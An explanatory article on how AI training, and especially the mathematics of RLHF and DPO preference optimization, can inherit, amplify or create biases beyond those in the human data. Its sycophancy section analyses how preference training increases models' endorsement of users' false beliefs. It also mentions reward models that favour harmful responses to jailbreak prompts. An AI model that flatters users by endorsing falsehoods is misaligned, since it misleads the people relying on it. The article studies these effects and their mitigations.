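# Biases that AI systems trained on human data do not share with the people who produced it

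## What it means for a bias to be in the model and not in the data

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from a huge amount of text written by people, and later from people's judgements about which of its answers are good. An image generator learns from pictures and their captions. When such a system favours men for engineering jobs, or one side of a political question, the bias is usually attributed to the people behind the training material, often correctly. But a system's output can also be more biased than its sources, or biased in a direction that none of them is. In those cases, the explanation must lie in the process that turns the data into output.

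Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, use "bias" to mean any deviation from a standard, an older and more neutral sense than the everyday one, which implies wrongdoing. The same thing can therefore be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. When they wrote, women made up 7.8% of American aerospace engineers, which departs from their share of the population, but we can't tell from the percentage alone whether it also departs from a moral standard. Similarly, a self-driving car that learned only from traffic in Pittsburgh may fit Pittsburgh perfectly and still be badly biased by the standard of driving across the whole United States.

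A claim that a language model is biased is incomplete unless it names the standard of comparison. There are at least four possible standards: the training data, the people who wrote it, the wider population, and some norm about what the answer ought to be. Suppose that 70% of the texts in a training set favour answer A on some question. People who favour A write more, so only 60% of the authors hold that view. The public, most of whom wrote none of the training data, splits evenly. A model that answers A 70% of the time is unbiased relative to its data, but ten points too high relative to the authors and twenty points too high relative to the public. If A is a factual error, the model should never give that answer under the norm.

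A developer may deliberately use statistically inaccurate data to satisfy a norm. Danks and London imagine a developer who trains a system for allocating health care on data that misdescribes the present, because accurate data would perpetuate an unjust status quo.

### Inherited, amplified and new biases

A model's bias can be inherited, amplified or new relative to its training data. If 70% of the answers in the data are A and the rest are B, a model with an inherited bias reproduces that skew at about the same strength, giving A about 70% of the time. An amplified bias has the same direction but is stronger, so the model might give A 95% of the time. A new bias is a skew that appears in none of the human sources or runs against them. For example, the model might give whichever option is listed first, regardless of how common each answer is in the data.

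None of these words implies blame. If 70% of sources give the correct date of a battle, a model that always gives that date serves users better than one that gives it 70% of the time.

New and amplified biases are also harder to tell apart in practice than in the example. People, too, lean towards options near the top of a list, a habit that survey researchers call primacy bias. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) test nine language models for this and other human response habits, using questions from the World Values Survey and ten kinds of change to the wording and answer options. A first-option habit in a model is therefore new only if people lack it or lean the other way. If people show it weakly and the model strongly, it is amplified. Telling these cases apart requires a human baseline,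 meaning real people's answers to the same task. The test also needs care, because a researcher in the example who always printed A first would record 95% for A and might mistake an effect of the list order for majority opinion.

### Where a skew can enter

Developers build a language model in stages, and each stage can add a skew or change the strength of one already there.

Developers begin by collecting text, mostly from the web, and filtering it. The article on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a side effect of one kind of filter, the blocklist. Blocklists drop any page containing certain words, which removes a disproportionate amount of text from and about minority groups, including discussion of sexual health among LGBTQI+ people.

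In the next stage, pre-training, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across all of that text. The result is a base model, which assigns a probability to every possible continuation. A perfect learner would match the proportions in the text, but a real network has limited capacity and has to generalise to questions that the text doesn't contain, so it can make errors that no one made in the text.

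The later stages of training, called post-training, turn the base model into an assistant. They usually start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on example answers with the same prediction objective. The examples come from far fewer people than web text does, or from another model, so the habits of a small group can have a large influence.

In preference training, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses those choices to fit a reward model, which scores new answers, and then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. Both methods favour whatever tends to win comparisons, and neither by itself requires the model to give each answer as often as raters prefer it. An answer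 preferred by a modest majority of raters can therefore become the one the model gives almost every time.

The last step is decoding, the rule that turns the model's probabilities into output. If A has a probability of 70% and the rule always takes the most probable option, the user sees A every time. Lowering a setting called temperature has a similar but milder effect. At a temperature of 0.5, probabilities of 70% and 30% become about 84% and 16%. Decoding involves no training, so the same model can look faithful to its data or more extreme depending on a setting.

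*Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2025), a philosophical essay on the idea of algorithmic bias, describes a longer pipeline that also includes the choice of problem and how people use the finished system. More usefully, Stinson separates where a bias is located from who is responsible for it. Careful people can gather skewed data, and well-meaning programmers can build an unsound model.

### Three views of what models do with human bias

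The oldest view is that a model reflects the biases in the human writing it was trained on. The best-known evidence for this view comes from *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017), which studied word embeddings, a simpler technique than today's language models. An embedding turns each word into a list of numbers (300 in this case) computed from the words that occur near it, so that words used in similar contexts end up close together. The paper adapted the Implicit Association Test to ready-made embeddings computed from 840 billion tokens of web text. In the original test, people sort words at speed, and they are quicker when a pairing, such as flowers with pleasant words, comes naturally to them. Instead of reaction time, the paper measured how much closer a word lies, on average, to one set of words than to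 another.

Every association tested also appeared in the model. Flowers were closer than insects to pleasant words, European-American names were closer than African-American names to pleasant words, and male names were closer than female names to words about careers. The distances between words also reflected facts about the population. Across 50 occupations, the closeness of the occupation's name to female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women among the Americans who did that job in 2015. For first names used by both sexes, the correlation with census figures was 0.84.

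An earlier draft, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, states the view in its purest form, that "bias is the regularities discovered". On this account, a learning algorithm with no built-in bias will still absorb prejudices, harmless associations and true statistics, and cannot reliably distinguish them. Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research put it more cautiously in Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots*, a news article on the 2017 paper, saying that as long as society has biases and machines learn from its data, the machines will likely reproduce them.

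The experiment shows that the skews are in the text and that a machine can recover them, but not whether the machine reproduces them at the same strength or amplifies them. The correlation would still be 0.90 if the embedding doubled every gap between occupations. Caliskan and colleagues warn that their effect sizes cannot be compared directly with those from human subjects, and they add in the draft that web text represents no single population. They also list as an advantage of the tool that embeddings substantially amplify the signal in raw word counts.

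In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) write that language models are "not just mirrors but amplifiers of bias", and that studies typically find larger effects in the models than in the training data and the people who produced it. They also argue that models add biases of their own. One example is a preference for text by language models over text by humans, which they think is unlikely to come from the data. Another is a bias towards made-up social groups that arises during a selection task. Old prejudice can't explain this bias because the groups are invented, and the experimenters controlled the real quality of the candidates. They also partly blame preference training, which they say teaches a model to state the unbiased answer while the biased association still drives its decisions.

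Their short commentary is only as strong as the studies it cites, and they acknowledge that nearly all of that research came from outsiders with no access to the training data. An outsider can show that a model is more biased than human subjects in a laboratory, but showing that it is more biased than its training data requires measuring the data. The commentary treats these two comparisons as one, though their results can differ because web text may be more biased than the volunteers in psychology experiments.

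A third position comes from survey research. Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?*, report that models asked to answer like survey respondents show a strong bias and little variation on each topic, and that the direction of the bias changes randomly from one topic to the next. An earlier version of the paper contrasts this "machine bias" with the view that models represent the population well enough to stand in for it, and with "social bias", the view that their answers favour particular social groups. Comparing a model's answers across topics can test these explanations. If a model had absorbed the outlook of, say, young urban graduates, its answers should resemble theirs on taxes, religion and immigration. If its answers resemble those of young urban graduates on taxes but those of elderly villagers on religion,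 neither reproducing nor exaggerating any one group's outlook would explain the pattern.

### What turns on the answer

In June 2020 a tool that sharpens blurred photographs turned a recognisable picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, replied on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He wrote that the tool's training pictures were mostly of white people, and that the exact same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Stinson, who recounts the exchange, takes LeCun's view as typical of how AI researchers think. It implies that a biased model should be fixed by changing its data.

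That conclusion follows if models reproduce the proportions in their training text, because reducing A's share of the text from 70% to 50% would reduce its share of the output to match. The conclusion is much weaker if models amplify those proportions, since a model could still answer A nearly every time after a reduction from 70% to 55%. If the model picks whichever option is listed first, changing A's share of the text will make no difference.

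The best-known advocates of the view that models mirror human bias proposed a separate component to govern how a system acts on what it has learned, rather than cleaning the data. Narayanan made the case in Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a blog post about the 2016 draft, arguing that removing bias from a model's representation of language necessarily removes some of the meaning. The computer scientist Hal Daumé III objected in the comments that "male" may correlate with "doctor" without being any part of what the word means. If Daumé is right, cleaning the data would lose less meaning than Narayanan feared.

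Hooker's 2021 essay *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* is the standard case against the view that bias comes only from data. Hooker first argues that rebalancing a dataset is seldom feasible with modern collections of text, images or video, because it requires knowing in advance which attributes cause trouble and having labels for them and for everything that can stand in for them. The second argument is that design choices have effects of their own. Most data has a long tail of rare cases, and compressing a model to make it smaller, or adding noise in training to protect privacy, reduces accuracy mainly in that tail. In the studies Hooker cites, compression preserved performance on the most frequent features at the expense of rare ones, including some tied to gender and age. The length of training also matters, because networks learn rare and difficult cases late, and stopping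 early leaves them poorly learned.

Hooker's evidence is about error rates in classifiers, so it applies to the opinions of a chatbot only by analogy. The data also still matters. Compression does this harm only where the data has few examples, and in Hooker's account the harm comes from the dataset and the model's design together. But the evidence is enough to refute the claim that a model merely passes on what was in its data. Hooker also thinks this claim survives partly because it is convenient for the people who design and train models, who can then regard bias as somebody else's job.

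For language models, the dispute is now about which stage of training causes bias, and the findings conflict. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), a study of more than 780 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), reports that social biases emerge very early in pre-training and then stay largely stable. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports much the same for cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in reasoning. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) traces geopolitical bias to post-training instead. These findings may all be correct, since they concern different biases. But a bias that appears in pre-training may come from the text or from the way the network learned from it, so the first two studies do not establish that the bias came from the data.

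### What researchers can observe

Researchers cannot distinguish the three classes by output alone. A model that answers A 95% of the time because 95% of its sources do will produce the same answers as a model that amplified a 70% majority to 95%. A study's possible conclusions therefore depend on how much its method reveals about the process that produced those answers.

Researchers who train a model themselves, on data whose composition they set, can observe the data, the effect of each training step, and the resulting model. But few people outside the large companies can afford to train a large model from scratch. Researchers can also use mathematical analysis to derive from the training objective what an ideal learner would do with a given majority in the data. This describes the mechanism exactly but doesn't show how closely real training follows it. When a developer publishes checkpoints,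 researchers can compare the model before and after a training stage to find where a skew arose, though often they still can't see the data.

Surveys and psychology experiments require only the finished model and a group of people to compare it with, so researchers can apply them to the most widely used commercial systems. These methods are good at measuring how much a model differs from people but reveal little about why. Tests for preferences that seem to have no human source also rely on output, and researchers using them have to show that something is absent from a body of text nobody outside the company can search. To narrow this gap in access, Marin-Llobet and colleagues want developers to give independent auditors checkpoints from successive training stages, keep old models available instead of retiring them, and disclose their data sources.

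## Mathematical analysis of preference training

Preference training can amplify a modest majority preference even if the raters are honest and the reward model describes their choices exactly. The amplification comes from the quantity that developers train the model to maximize.

### From a majority of raters to a near-certain answer

Suppose raters compare two answers to a question, A and B, and a share p of them prefers A. To turn such choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every answer a reward r, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

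p = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Rearranging gives r(A) − r(B) = log(p / (1 − p)), so the reward gap is the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks A. An 80/20 split means odds of 4 to 1 and a gap of about 1.39, while a 55/45 split gives a gap of about 0.20. This step adds no distortion, because the exact split can be calculated from the gap.

The next step trains the language model to maximize

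average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over answers y sampled from π. It is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every answer, and it grows as their probabilities move apart. Developers include the penalty because training for reward without it leads the model to produce odd text that the reward model overrates.

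*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best possible solution. Take the derivative of the objective with respect to the probability of each answer, add a constant λ to keep the probabilities summing to 1, and set the result to zero:

r(y) − β × (log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Since λ is the same for every answer, solving for π(y) gives

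π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Dividing A's probability by B's and substituting the reward gap leaves

π(A) / π(B) = (π₀(A) / π₀(B)) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, the trained model's odds are the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. The table shows A's share of the output in that case.

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
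|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

The model reproduces the raters' split only at β = 1. According to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), developers typically choose values between 0.01 and 0.1, which raise the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. A β of 0.1 changes the raters' split by the same arithmetic that a decoding temperature of 0.1 applies to a model's probabilities, except that the change is in the model itself.

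Trained on reward alone, the model would always give the answer with the highest reward, because a weighted average is highest when all the weight is on the highest value. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the example of a 51% majority, whose preferred answer the model would give every time. The penalty counteracts this by discouraging moves away from the starting model, and β sets its strength. When β is small, even a tiny gain in reward outweighs the penalty for a large move.

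DPO has no separate reward model, but it leads to the same solution as RLHF. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) explains that this solution can be rearranged to give the reward as β × log(π(y) / π₀(y)) plus a constant. Putting that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula cancels the constant and leaves a loss that depends only on the two models and the raters' choices.

When a question has more than two answers, the lead over the runner-up matters more than the size of the majority. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which four options get 55%, 20%, 15% and 10%. If the rewards are the logarithms of those shares and the starting model is neutral, a β of 0.1 gives the leading option about 99.996% of the output. An option with the same 55% share would get only 88% of the output if there were a single alternative with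 45%.

### What the starting model contributes

No real starting model is neutral. Suppose the starting model gives A 80% of the time and the raters split 55/45 for A. At β = 0.1, the trained model gives A about 97% of the time, compared with 88% for a neutral starting model. If the starting model gives A only 20% of the time, the trained model gives it 65% of the time. If the starting model gives A less than about 12% of the time, the trained model gives it less than half the time, even though most raters prefer it.

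Setting β to 1 doesn't remove this distortion. If raters split 55/45, a model that starts with 80% on the majority answer ends at 83%, and one that starts with 20% ends at 23%. Earlier work attributed the distortion to the reward model, either because one score cannot express a divided population or because the reward model overfits limited data. Xiao and colleagues base their argument on the starting model's effect, and prove that the distortion occurs even with an oracle, a reward model that represents human preferences perfectly. Standard RLHF would match the raters in general only if β were 1 and the starting model spread its probability evenly over all valid answers. Xiao and colleagues also show that replacing the KL divergence with any other f-divergence doesn't remove the problem.

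Unlike majority amplification, this distortion can favour either side, and it comes from what the model learned before the raters were involved. The raters do not share the bias of the model that ends at 23%, but the model may have inherited it from the web text.

The starting model's influence can be large. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from the models Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the starting model's preference within a pair was very often close to 0% or 100%, while the reward model's preferences were spread much more evenly. They suspect that answer length is partly responsible. An answer's probability is a product with one factor per token, so a long answer is usually far less probable than a short one, regardless of content.

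Preference matching, the proposed remedy, works backwards from the desired result, π(y) ∝ exp(r(y)). To make this the best solution, the extra term in the objective must satisfy a differential equation whose solution is −log π(y), up to terms that don't affect the optimum. The average of −log π(y) is the entropy of the model's output, a measure of how widely it spreads. The new objective is therefore reward plus entropy, with a weight of exactly 1 on the entropy and no reference to the starting model.

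The pure form of the method failed to produce readable text, because almost all possible strings of tokens are nonsense and an objective that rewards spreading probability gives some to them. OPT-1.3B's perplexity, which measures how unpredictable its text is (lower is usually better), rose above 2,300, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the entropy term only to answers that are reasonably probable under the starting model and kept the ordinary penalty for the rest.

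To test this version, they measured the divergence between the trained model's preferences within pairs of answers and those of the reward model, where zero would be a perfect match. The divergence fell by 29% for Llama-2-7B, from 2.23 to 1.57, and by 41% for OPT-1.3B, from 1.16 to 0.68, but both models remained well short of a match. The Llama answers also became more than twice as long. Because the comparison is with the reward model, the figures don't measure how close either model came to the preferences of actual people.

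### Splitting the penalty in two

Slocum and colleagues keep the starting model in the objective but reduce its influence. The KL penalty combines two quantities, the entropy of the trained model and its cross-entropy with the starting model, which measures how improbable the starting model finds the trained model's answers. In standard training, β weights both. Slocum and colleagues give the entropy a weight of its own, α, and call the method Soft Preference Learning. The best solution for two answers becomes

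π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(β/α) × p(y)^(1/α)

where p(y) is the share of raters who prefer y. Setting α = β gives back standard RLHF. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the pure form of preference matching. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, a 55/45 split and a starting model at 80% lead to about 58%, compared with 97% for standard training at the same β.

The researchers tested Soft Preference Learning on versions of Mistral-7B, an open language model. When asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a relative, the model trained with DPO kept giving the doctor the same name. Raising the decoding temperature to 1.4 made the output more varied but also produced broken text. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature in all nine comparisons, each of which paired a measure of quality with a measure of diversity. In six of the nine, it also beat all the other sampling methods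 they tried.

On mathematics problems, more varied answers helped only where a single attempt was likely to fail. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems, but Soft Preference Learning beat it by 10% on the hardest problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, when each model had 128 attempts. On multiple-choice tests, the DPO model's confidence matched its accuracy less closely than the base model's did. Adding enough entropy corrected this without lowering accuracy.

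Most of these experiments measure variety, accuracy and confidence. They support the claim that standard training concentrates output too much, but they don't establish that the method reproduces a population's views. Slocum and colleagues got their best results between standard training and full proportionality, because quality dropped as α approached 1.

They attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes it to maximizing average reward, which drives the ratio between a better and a worse outcome ever higher. The formula supports this second account, at least on the source of the pressure, because removing the penalty makes concentration total and increasing β reduces it. But with the penalty in place, the ratio stops at a finite value. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*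 (2025) proves that the solution never gives zero probability to an answer that the starting model could produce, and presents this as protection against mode collapse. The proof is correct, but a minority answer with a probability of 0.0001% would appear only about once in a million responses.

### Answers that deserve equal reward

Concentration is also a problem when the reward does not depend on anyone's opinion. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) study the best solution of the same objective for any reward, including the automatic checks that developers use for mathematics and code. If the starting model finds two answers equally probable and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, the better answer becomes more than 10^43 times as likely as the other.

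If two correct answers both score 1, the formula keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the starting model, for any β. A correct but unusual answer therefore stays unusual however long training lasts. In the conference version of their paper, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) conclude that the objective itself causes the loss of diversity, whichever algorithm is used for training.

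They illustrated this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to produce either a 1 or a 2, giving full reward for either. Across a range of β and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which was already more likely in the starting model. Their fix gives extra reward to good answers that have low probability in the starting model, with the amount set to make all good answers equally likely. Many runs with this change produced 1 and 2 about equally often. Equal probability is the right target for random digits, but the fix would turn a 55/45 split of opinion into 50/50 if both opinions counted as good.

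GX-Chen and colleagues also find that reversing the direction of the KL divergence, which many researchers expected to preserve variety, can produce equally concentrated solutions. Li et al. (2026), however, argue in *The Choice of Divergence* that a well-chosen divergence is a powerful tool for keeping reasoning models diverse. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because a different divergence can preserve more variety without making the output match anyone's preferences.

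### Whose majority wins

A reward model ranks the answer most raters prefer first when there are only two answers, but it may not when there are three or more. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that if raters compare all pairs equally often, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that in effect scores each option by its average chance of beating the others.

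Suppose 55% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C with 55% of the vote. B gets 45% against A and 100% against C, so it averages 72.5% and has the higher Borda count. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these votes gives B a reward about 0.53 above A's, and at β = 0.1 a neutral starting model ends up answering B about 99.5% of the time. Preference training can therefore amplify an answer that would lose a straight vote, in this case by 55% to 45%.

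The Borda count also doesn't measure how strongly people hold their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom are well off and rate its answers lower when they mention Pell Grants, the American aid programme for low-income students. Hearing about the grants is a small nuisance to these applicants but a great benefit to the poorer ones, so average welfare is higher if the chatbot mentions them. The reward model nevertheless learns to score answers higher when they leave the grants out. If the split is 80/20, a neutral model trained at β = 0.1 would mention the grants about once in a million answers.

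Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the ratings but that the reward model never sees, such as each rater's income or the instructions given to raters. They trained reward models on a dataset in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, then used the models to score responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful answer. The model trained only on harmlessness preferred the harmful response for 3.7% of the prompts. The model trained on the pooled data did so for 25.1%, because a harmful answer is often the more "helpful" one.

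### Sycophancy

Raters can also be biased toward whatever the user believes, instead of toward a fixed side. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse what the user seems to believe even when it is false, and it often grows stronger after preference training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the conditions under which it does. In the paper, β is the reciprocal of the penalty weight, so a large β means strong optimization. The paper's main result is given below with β as the penalty weight, to match the formulas above.

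Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and let A(y) be 1 if answer y endorses it and 0 if y corrects it. At the optimum, training changes the rate of endorsement by

Cov(A(y), exp(r(y)/β)) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(r(y)/β), and both the covariance and the average are over the starting model's answers. Since Z is positive, sycophancy rises exactly when the covariance is positive, which means that endorsing answers have a higher average value of exp(r/β) than corrections do.

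Suppose the starting model endorses the false belief 30% of the time, and every endorsing answer scores 0.2 more than every correction, a gap that a 55/45 lean among raters is enough to produce. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of endorsement by about 7.4, which raises the rate from 30% to 76%. The rate rises less if the model rarely endorses the belief at the start. From 1%, the same gap raises it to only 7%.

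When optimization is weak (large β), exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so the condition reduces to whether endorsing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. If they do, sycophancy rises. This mean gap is much easier to measure, but it can mislead when optimization is strong, because the exponential gives very large weight to the few answers with the highest rewards. Suppose every correction scores 0, nine in ten endorsing answers score −0.2, and the remaining tenth, which raters especially like, score 0.5. The mean gap is −0.13, in favour of correction. Starting from 30%, endorsement falls to 28% at β = 1 but rises to about 87% at β = 0.1.

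Optimization cannot create the gap in mean reward between endorsing and correcting answers, so Shapira and colleagues trace it to the people who rate the answers. Only comparisons between an endorsing answer and a correcting one can separate the two groups, so they take the log-odds that raters prefer the endorsing answer in each such pair and average them. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices perfectly, the gap is positive exactly when this average is positive. If the fit is imperfect, the gap is still positive whenever the average exceeds a bound that depends on the size of the error.

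The average can differ from a simple count of wins. If raters favour endorsement 60/40 in nine pairs out of ten but reject it 99 to 1 in the tenth, the average is slightly negative, so the mean gap favours correction. Balancing the dataset between political camps would not help either. Raters who reward agreement with a left-wing user on one prompt and with a right-wing user on the next have no overall political lean, but the reward model still learns that agreement is good.

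It is less clear why raters would do this. They may find agreement more supportive, or they may share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes contribute much, sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but don't test it.

The same logic applies without further training the language model. In best-of-N sampling, a developer draws N answers from the model and shows the user the one with the highest reward. The change in endorsement is then N × Cov(A(y), U(y)^(N−1)), where U(y) is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than y. As N grows, the factor U(y)^(N−1) concentrates the weight on the highest-reward answers, much as a small β does. The formula is exact because best-of-N sampling does not depend on training reaching an optimum.

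Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction. Among all models that are no more sycophantic than the starting model, they find the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF solution. A developer can reach it by subtracting a fixed amount from the reward of endorsing answers:

λ = β × log(m₁ / m₀), or zero if that is negative

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over endorsing and correcting answers. In the example with a constant gap of 0.2, λ is simply 0.2. The correction requires a reliable way of detecting endorsement, which is hard when users only hint at what they believe, and a model under training pressure may exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with it, although they point out that Papadatos and Freedman had already reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling with a similar penalty.

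They took factual questions from existing tests and added pressure from the user, either a suggestion of a wrong answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or a challenge to the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 endorsing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. When they applied best-of-N sampling, sycophancy rose with N on those prompts and fell on the others, as predicted. A model trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic than it had been before RLHF.

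The split between prompts is the most convincing part of this evidence, because the same procedure moved behaviour in opposite directions depending on a gap measured beforehand on another model's answers. But the reward models favoured correction on most prompts, so preference training doesn't make models more sycophantic in every case. The experiments also start with finished reward models, so they don't test the link from raters to reward. That link, which would make sycophancy an amplified human bias, rests on the theory and on earlier studies of rating data.

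### How far the argument holds

All of these formulas except the one for best-of-N describe the best possible solution, which real training may not reach. Developers often stop early, which leaves the model nearer its starting point. Xiao and colleagues accept that this reduces the distortion but note that it can't remove it, because the training target is still biased. Training can also go past the optimum. In the experiment with 1 and 2, both answers earned the same reward, so the formula predicts that training would preserve the starting ratio. Unless the starting model almost never produced a 2, the runs that settled on one number became more concentrated than their objective required. How strongly real models amplify a majority therefore has to be measured.

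The effect of the exponent 1/β also depends on the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a published β of 0.1 raises the raters' odds to the tenth power only if the rewards are the raters' log-odds, without rescaling. Those odds reflect everything that sways the raters, including the content of an answer and a taste for familiar text.

A stronger objection is that developers sometimes want amplification. Slocum and colleagues report that raters disagreed 37% of the time in the dataset they used, and that much of this is thought to be random error. Suppose everyone agrees on what a good answer is, but each rater clicks the wrong button 20% of the time. The data then show an 80/20 split even though no one holds the minority view. A model that matched the data would give the worse answer one time in five, while standard training would remove the error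 almost entirely, much as a majority vote does. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the disagreement is independent noise of the same kind for every answer, the reward model ranks answers by their true average value. But noise and real disagreement can produce the same 80/20 split. Training also amplifies shared misconceptions, because they too appear in the data as a majority.

Matching is the right aim when people need the distribution itself. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain that wants to know whether its customers would prefer a vegan dish or a spicy meat one. A 90/10 split calls for a different menu from a 60/40 split, and a model that always gives the majority answer hides the difference. Matching also suits a model that stands in for survey respondents, or one that has to suggest many different approaches to a problem. Xiao and colleagues ask for matching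 only on questions that have no single correct answer.

Even on those questions, matching can serve an individual user badly. A model that argues for A to 55% of users and for B to the rest reproduces the split exactly, but no user learns from it that opinion is divided. It would often be better to describe both views in the same answer. Matching wouldn't help the college applicants either, since the chatbot would mention Pell Grants in one conversation out of five, whatever the student's income. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an economic analysis of this kind of choice. In its model, RLHF makes users better off when their objective is stable and the reward reflects it. When users want different things, concentrating the output on one weighting of their goals reduces flexibility, and Gans recommends leaving preferences to a later step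 that users can adjust.

A perfectly matched model would also match only the people who rated its answers, whose views may differ from the public's.

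## Sampling effects in what people write, what a model learns and what it outputs

Online text has the same problem as a pool of raters, because a small and unusual group of people writes most of it. Pew Research Center (2019) found that, among American adults with public Twitter accounts, 6% wrote 73% of the tweets that mentioned national politics. *Disproportionate Voices* (Kim and Noh, 2025) analysed 260 million comments by 6.2 million people on South Korea's largest news platform between 2008 and 2020. The most active tenth of commenters wrote half the comments, and the least active half wrote 15%. The imbalance was greatest under political news and rose sharply during presidential elections. Frequent commenters were also more likely to post hostile comments.

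When some people write much more than others, a model that matches their combined text exactly can get the majority view wrong. Suppose the most active tenth of commenters write half of the comments, and 70% of them hold view A, compared with 45% of the other commenters. Then 47.5% of all commenters hold A, but A appears in 57.5% of the comments, so a model that reproduces this share presents a minority view as the majority view. People who never comment are missing from this text. *The Tip of the Iceberg* (2025), a preprint by Oswald, Schulz and colleagues, warns that both citizens and researchers are prone to misjudge this silent majority from what the active minority posts.

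### What people leave unsaid

People seldom write down what everyone takes for granted, so text also misrepresents what they know. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, call the gap between the world and its description in text "reporting bias". In about a trillion words of web text, they found "murdered" four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" fifteen times as often as "was on time". Americans had over 100,000 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes in 2006, but plane crashes appeared in the web text more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

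Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons why the frequency of things in text differs from their frequency in the world. One is the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, which tells speakers to give as much information as the listener needs and no more. The other is that people write about what interests them. Software that treats the two frequencies as the same can reach absurd conclusions. Cyc, a long-running project to give computers common sense, once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because its information about that period covered only famous people.

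The standard example in language models is the colour of bananas. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) reports that "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books, although the people who wrote those books surely knew what colour bananas usually are. Paik and colleagues asked crowd workers how often 521 everyday objects come in each of eleven colours. For objects with one typical colour, the colour that books mention most often with the object was the right one only 44% of the time. The language models RoBERTa and GPT-2 were right 43% and 40% of the time.

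Much larger models did better in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022), which tested GPT-3 and PaLM on the same objects. With five worked examples in the prompt, the largest versions named the typical colour of single-colour objects 82% and 81% of the time. As PaLM's size increased, its answers across all the objects also came to correlate more closely with people's judgements than with the counts from books.

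These models may not have departed from their text. The counts cover only phrases in which a colour comes directly before an object. People rarely write sentences that begin "most bananas are", but when they do, the next word is probably "yellow". Liu and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. A large model can use the whole context, so it may recover what writers believe from the few places where they state it. It does not always recover this fully. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) found that the models of the time gave better estimates than raw text for common but unmentioned events, but that their estimates for very rare events were even more inflated than those from the text.

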